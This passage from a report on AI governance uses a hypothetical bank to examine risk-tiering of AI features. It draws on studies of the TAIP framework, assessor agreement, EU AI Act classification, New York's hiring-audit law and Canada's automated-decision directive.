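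Software could also gather and combine the evidence. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that occasional audits can't keep up with AI agents, some of which exist for only seconds. The paper takes its approach from cyber security, where companies already monitor their defences continuously.

In TAIP, an organisation's leaders start with a claim, such as "the assistant protects confidential data". Staff divide the claim into objectives, list the risks to each one, and link each risk to pass-or-fail tests. Software calculates the pass rate of each test, combines the rates using weights the organisation has chosen, and compares the result at each level with a threshold. The final score is green, amber or red.

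Lupo and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented firm with 2,000 staff, which uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and a custom agent that it built.

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, four tests | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Resistance to attack and misuse, three tests | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Fail |
| Whole claim | | 0.818 | 0.80 | "Green with Exceptions" |

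The second part failed mainly because 3 of 10 simulated attacks succeeded. The claim still passed because good scores for things like logging made up for the failure. With these weights, a claim with perfect scores on the other six tests would score exactly 0.80 and pass even if every attack succeeded. Risk scores that add points have the same weakness, and a floor rule would fix it. Lupo and colleagues recognise the danger and reply that the method records each failure and requires someone to fix it. That helps only if the executive who sees "green" also reads the exceptions.

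Some of the seven tests also check only that a protection is switched on, and not that it works.

The example shows that people can carry out the calculation. Lupo and colleagues also rated TAIP and thirteen existing frameworks on readiness for continuous monitoring, and only TAIP reached the required level in all three areas. But they designed the rating scale themselves, which they acknowledge could favour TAIP. They leave a working software version for future research, and they haven't shown that TAIP finds problems sooner than ordinary sampling or prevents any harm.

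The bank can still use the idea for facts that software can check every day, such as the model version, the agent's permissions and the payment limits. It wouldn't have helped much with the complaint tickets, because the original summariser's tests didn't cover tickets and would all have kept passing.

### Whether assessors agree

The bank should also audit the tiering scheme itself. A good start is to have two people tier the same 100 features separately, then compare their answers. Suppose each rates 20 features as high-risk (Tier 3 or 4), and they agree on 80 of the 100.

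| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: low |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high | 10 | 10 |
| First assessor: low | 10 | 70 |

Agreement on 80% sounds good, but most features are low-risk, so the assessors would often agree by luck. If each picked 20 features at random, they would agree on about 68: both would say "high" for 4 and "low" for 64. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

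kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Of the 30 features that at least one assessor rated as high-risk, the assessors agreed on only 10. A feature's tier would therefore depend heavily on who assessed it.

Kappa depends on how many features the assessors rate as high-risk, so the bank can't easily compare it between departments with different mixes of features. If each assessor had rated 50 features as high-risk and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.62 in the original example. The 20 disagreements are more useful than kappa, because the assessors can discuss each one and find out which question they understood differently. Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong, for example if neither knows that the complaints system feeds the refund agent.

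Research on the EU's AI Act suggests where disagreements come from. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company classified AI systems using an online questionnaire. Researchers watched eleven of them, and several of the eleven answered a question about prohibited uses by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended use. People also struggled with systems whose purpose was still vague. Of the other 67, who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Most opened the definitions or examples, but only 9% clicked for an expert's contact details. The study didn't measure whether people classified systems correctly or whether two people would classify the same system alike.

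Specialists also have trouble classifying AI systems by risk. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German initiative appliedAI, classified 106 business systems under drafts of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% undecided. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are out of date because the final Act added exceptions that weren't in the drafts. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, some systems were unclear only because their descriptions lacked detail.

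The institute later classified German start-ups by their riskiest use of AI. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports that 69 of the 628 start-ups, or 11%, could not be clearly classified. Of the rest, 25.4% were high-risk. The lower share of unclear cases may reflect a clearer law, but the institute also used a different method on a different group of companies.

### Incentives to under-classify

When a feature's tier is unclear, the team can choose, and it usually has a reason to choose the lower one. A Tier 1 feature needs a couple of weeks of testing, while a Tier 3 feature can take months and require a senior executive's approval.

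New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters treat the tool's score as one factor among several.

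For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools were out of scope. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

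The published audits were often poor evidence. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator instead of real applicants' scores. Employers could also rely on pooled results that included little or no data from their own hiring. The law requires an audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report over the old one at the same web address, and missing version numbers made it hard to tell whether the tool had changed. The bank can avoid both problems by keeping every old assessment and recording the model version on each one.

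New York City's checks under its AI hiring law missed most of the apparent problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit from December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations.

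A feature can also go without a tier because nobody listed it. In a separate follow-up audit of AI in New York's own agencies, the state comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State (2026).

Canada's experience is similar in some ways. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, found that departments had published only five assessments since the rules took effect in April 2019. The three officials offered innocent explanations: the rules covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had taken up staff time, and some departments may not have known about the rules. They also noted that the government had not disciplined anyone under the Directive. By 2024, nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department, according to World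 Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That department may use more automation than others or report it more carefully.

The 2024 review proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a report confirming that the system complies, though an official could still approve an inaccurate assessment.

### Finding features that avoided review

The bank's auditors can start by looking for AI features missing from the inventory. The model vendor's bills, network logs and staff expense claims should show who is paying for AI and which systems connect to it. The auditors can also work backwards from the payment system, listing everything that can start a payment and checking whether any of it acts on an AI output. They would then find a refund agent that someone had split into a harmless-looking recommender and an ordinary script, even if the two had different owners.

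Auditors should check each feature's description against its logs. If a clerk is described as reviewing every output, but the log shows that clerks approve most of them within three seconds, the feature is more autonomous than described. Auditors should also look closely at features that only just qualify for a lower tier, and at groups of small features that share an owner, a data source and a release date.

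Auditors should also reassess a random sample of features without seeing the original tiers. If the original assessors made only honest mistakes, the auditors should move about as many features down as up. Suppose they change 14 tiers, 12 of them upwards. If moves up and down were equally likely, at least 12 of the 14 would be upwards less than 1% of the time, so probably either the original assessors favoured lower tiers or the auditors favoured higher ones. A third person can settle which by reviewing the 14 cases.

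Finally, the auditors should test the routes for reporting problems, as New York State's auditors did. For example, they could submit 20 invented error reports through the buttons and phone numbers that staff and customers use, and count how many reach the feature's owner.

Reducing the incentive to understate a feature's tier may work better than catching teams that do it. If the Tier 3 review has a six-month queue, teams will try hard to avoid it. A shorter queue would make it easier to be honest, as would letting a team that reports its own mistake keep the feature running with tighter limits during the new assessment.

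### Many small risks

A tier describes one feature, but the bank bears the risk of all of them together. Suppose it has 40 low-tier features, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Each feature might deserve its light review, and yet the bank should expect a serious incident about every two or three years.

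The features may not fail independently, especially if they share a model. In the extreme case, one bad update makes all 40 fail together. The average is still 0.4 incidents a year, and the chance of any incident in a year is only 1%, but the bank would face 40 incidents at once. It might be unable to handle that many even if it could handle one at a time.

Someone should be responsible for the low tiers as a group. They can limit the total expected number of incidents, stagger model updates so that a few features receive each new version first, and make sure one person can switch off every feature that uses a faulty model. Shared safeguards like these take less work than giving all 40 features a Tier 3 review.

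### Whether tiers predict harm

None of the studies of the AI Act, Local Law 144 or Canada's Directive discussed here tests whether systems in higher tiers later cause more harm. Schnitzer and colleagues studied how people classify systems, appliedAI counted the resulting classifications, and the New York and Canadian studies mostly examined whether organisations followed the rules.

The bank can compare its tiers with later incidents, but safeguards and monitoring also affect the number of incidents it records. Higher tiers get stronger safeguards, so a scheme that works well could make Tier 4 features cause fewer incidents than Tier 1 features. Closer monitoring raises the recorded number in higher tiers, because the bank will discover more of the incidents that do occur. Counting blocked errors can help the bank separate a feature's risk from the effect of its safeguards. If the payment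 system stops the refund agent from overpaying 30 times in a month, the agent was risky even though no customer lost money.

The bank will also have few incidents to compare. Suppose it has 40 low-tier and 10 high-tier features, and one feature in each group has a serious incident. The rates are 2.5% in the low tiers and 10% in the high tiers, but this difference is weak evidence for the scheme. If two incidents hit different features at random, at least one would be in the high-tier group about 36% of the time. Several banks could get better evidence by pooling their records, provided they defined tiers and incidents in the same way.

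The bank can learn more from the details of each incident than from the rates. Investigators should reread the five answers that determined the feature's tier and mark any that turned out to be false. If a Tier 1 feature seriously harmed a customer because its assessors didn't know that another system used its output, the bank should check every other Tier 1 feature for the same oversight.
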